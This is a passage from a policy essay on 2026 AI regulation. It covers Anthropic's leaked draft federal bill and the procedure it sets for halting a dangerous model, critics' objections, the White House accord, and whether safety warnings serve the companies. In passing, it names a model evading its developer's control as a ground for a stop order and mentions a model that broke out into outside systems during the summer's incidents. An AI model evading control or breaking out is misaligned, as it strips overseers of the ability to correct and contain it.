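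The best evidence in these cases that a warning affected lawmakers concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the race when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning jolted some lawmakers into paying attention while Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill. LaCasse goes further in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, saying that the resignation largely motivated the bill. However, LaCasse relies on Gold's unnamed sources, so the two articles amount to one report. The bill was also already under way, and the attack on Hugging Face that July had given senators another reason to act.

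California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A company that backs such a bill may want the certification, the legal protection or both. One way to find out is to remove the protection and see whether the company still supports the bill. Amodei later wrote, in a November 30 essay that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

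On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a national agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit such evaluators two weeks earlier, so the accord probably changed little for them. It would matter more if it led Meta, Nvidia or xAI to admit auditors they would otherwise have kept out. The accord also suited the president, who had just ruled out slowing AI development. The developers had asked for help in slowing down together, and he could instead hold a ceremony at which each promised to police itself.

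### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic made the most detailed request of any developer, in a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Politico published the draft against Anthropic's wishes on October 16, 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers, The Straits Times reports.

The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and run a strong security programme. The quarrel has mostly been about how the government could stop a dangerous model. On December 1 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called this a brake that "seems designed to be very hard to pull". Putting his account together with Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines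 its ‘safety first’ approach*, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent danger reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer may pay the evaluator, so long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.
2. The Secretary of Commerce personally signs a detailed case that a catastrophe is imminent and that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It also has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or do more than $1 billion in damage.
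3. The department takes the case to a federal court in Washington, DC. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and has to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
4. If the judge grants the order, it expires after 45 days. To renew it, the department has to prove the whole case again.

No other federal agency could halt a model on its own, although the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not halting the model.

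The requirement that the danger be imminent may be a bigger obstacle than the number of deaths. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify, since the draft requires a "present or impending" risk. In a population of about 8 billion, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, 16 million times the threshold of 50, but a judge could still rule that the danger was not yet impending.

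The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure of risks, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. That would remove most of what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights and whistleblowers, and their ordinary liability law.

The draft might also take away states' power to halt a dangerous model, but this is less certain. It mentions state action to suspend a model "by statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action", which Hashim and Calvin read as an attempt to forbid such action. Wiblin noticed that the clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep the power. He thinks the clause makes little sense unless somebody meant to take that power away.

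Critics also compared the draft with what Anthropic had asked for in June. Quartz (2026) lists four catastrophic risks in the June framework. One of them, AI that speeds up AI development, is not among the draft's three grounds for a stop order. Alex Bores quoted the framework's condition for overriding state law, that the federal regime be at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and said the draft didn't meet it. His comments and several others appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

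Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He thought its provisions on evaluators' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's, but that it was weaker than the Act in two important ways, because it would give the government little power to make new rules and would make the emergency power to stop a model harder to use. He also objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, which he said would lead them to compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

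Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered at length in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that:

- The company would revise the language on preemption, to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down.
- Courts should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, as they do with urgent workplace and chemical hazards, but the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.
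- The thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The draft already reflected the summer's incidents, since a court could halt a model's internal use, and developers would have to report a model that broke out and got into outside systems.

He also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left the states free to regulate. This may well be true, but it was a better reason for compromise in the summer than in late October, when the Democrats were about to win. Mowshowitz adds that the comparison with workplace safety works against Anthropic, because in that field a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

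Amodei then moved further in his November 30 essay, writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". This is a real change from the October draft, and Wiblin's December 1 criticism doesn't account for it. It is still unconfirmed whether "most areas" includes the power to halt a model, and whether the 45-day limit and the rule against deference will remain after the rewrite.

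The draft is an odd product of the careful-first argument. Anthropic's supporters expected it to use its position near the front of the race to get stronger rules, and it did get a hearing in Congress. But if nobody outside a company can easily stop a model, each company has to decide for itself when to stop, which is tolerable only if all of them are careful. Wiblin argues that even if Anthropic had completely solved alignment, somebody would still have to stop the more reckless developers.

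The most likely reason Anthropic narrowed the bill's emergency stop power is that it fears the federal government. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and in June the government made it suspend its models. Kelsey Piper, a journalist, concluded that Anthropic is terrified of an executive branch that can force it to stop at a moment's notice. Bullock thinks that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers for this reason. Wiblin also sympathises, but suggests the simple remedy of letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that a dangerous model could be stopped even if one official in Washington refused to act. Drafts of the bill from before the June suspension, if they exist, could show whether the suspension led Anthropic to narrow the stop power.

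### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Trump's draft order called safety laws the work of people who spread fear to capture regulation, and many people who dislike Trump suspect the same thing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers three versions of this suspicion. The first is that warnings are advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of useful work such as accounting. The second is that warnings distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is that companies want the public to think AI is so dangerous that only a few large, well-connected firms should be allowed to build it.

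Alexander first replies that experts outside the companies share the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, have become campaigners. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Others have risked money to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

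His second reply is that the founders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped to get the organisations building AI to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of developers to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

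This is close to decisive evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell AI, distract people or win favours, because nobody in 2013 would have been planning to market a company he founded in 2021. It is weaker evidence against the claim that companies now choose when and how to repeat a sincere warning because it helps them. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence than anyone's biography against the suspicion that the warnings distract people.

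The claim that companies want rules to shut out competitors is more plausible for some competitors than for others. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A small start-up would be exempt, which counts against the usual story that big companies use rules to burden small ones with paperwork. Export controls, however, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whether Amodei supports the controls out of fear, patriotism or commercial interest.

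The American companies also disagree about what the rules should be. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, while Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A good part of the industry was paying to oppose stricter rules, which counts against the idea that the warnings were an industry plot to bring them about.

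Alexander's evidence doesn't address the milder suspicion that sincere people lobby for rules that happen to suit them. Someone who has feared superintelligence since 2013 and runs a company that the government has treated badly could sincerely conclude that it should be hard for the government to stop a model. The October draft looks very much like the result of such reasoning. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still doesn't think the industry should police itself.

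Comparing what a company says in public with what it gives lawmakers in private is the best way to check whether it tells the story because it is convenient, which is why the leak was so useful. Trahan's rewritten bill will allow another comparison in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting, add audits for recursive self-improvement, and leave stronger state laws in place. As described, the bill is close to what Amodei asked for on November 30, so his request can be compared with whether Anthropic's lobbyists support the bill or try to narrow it.
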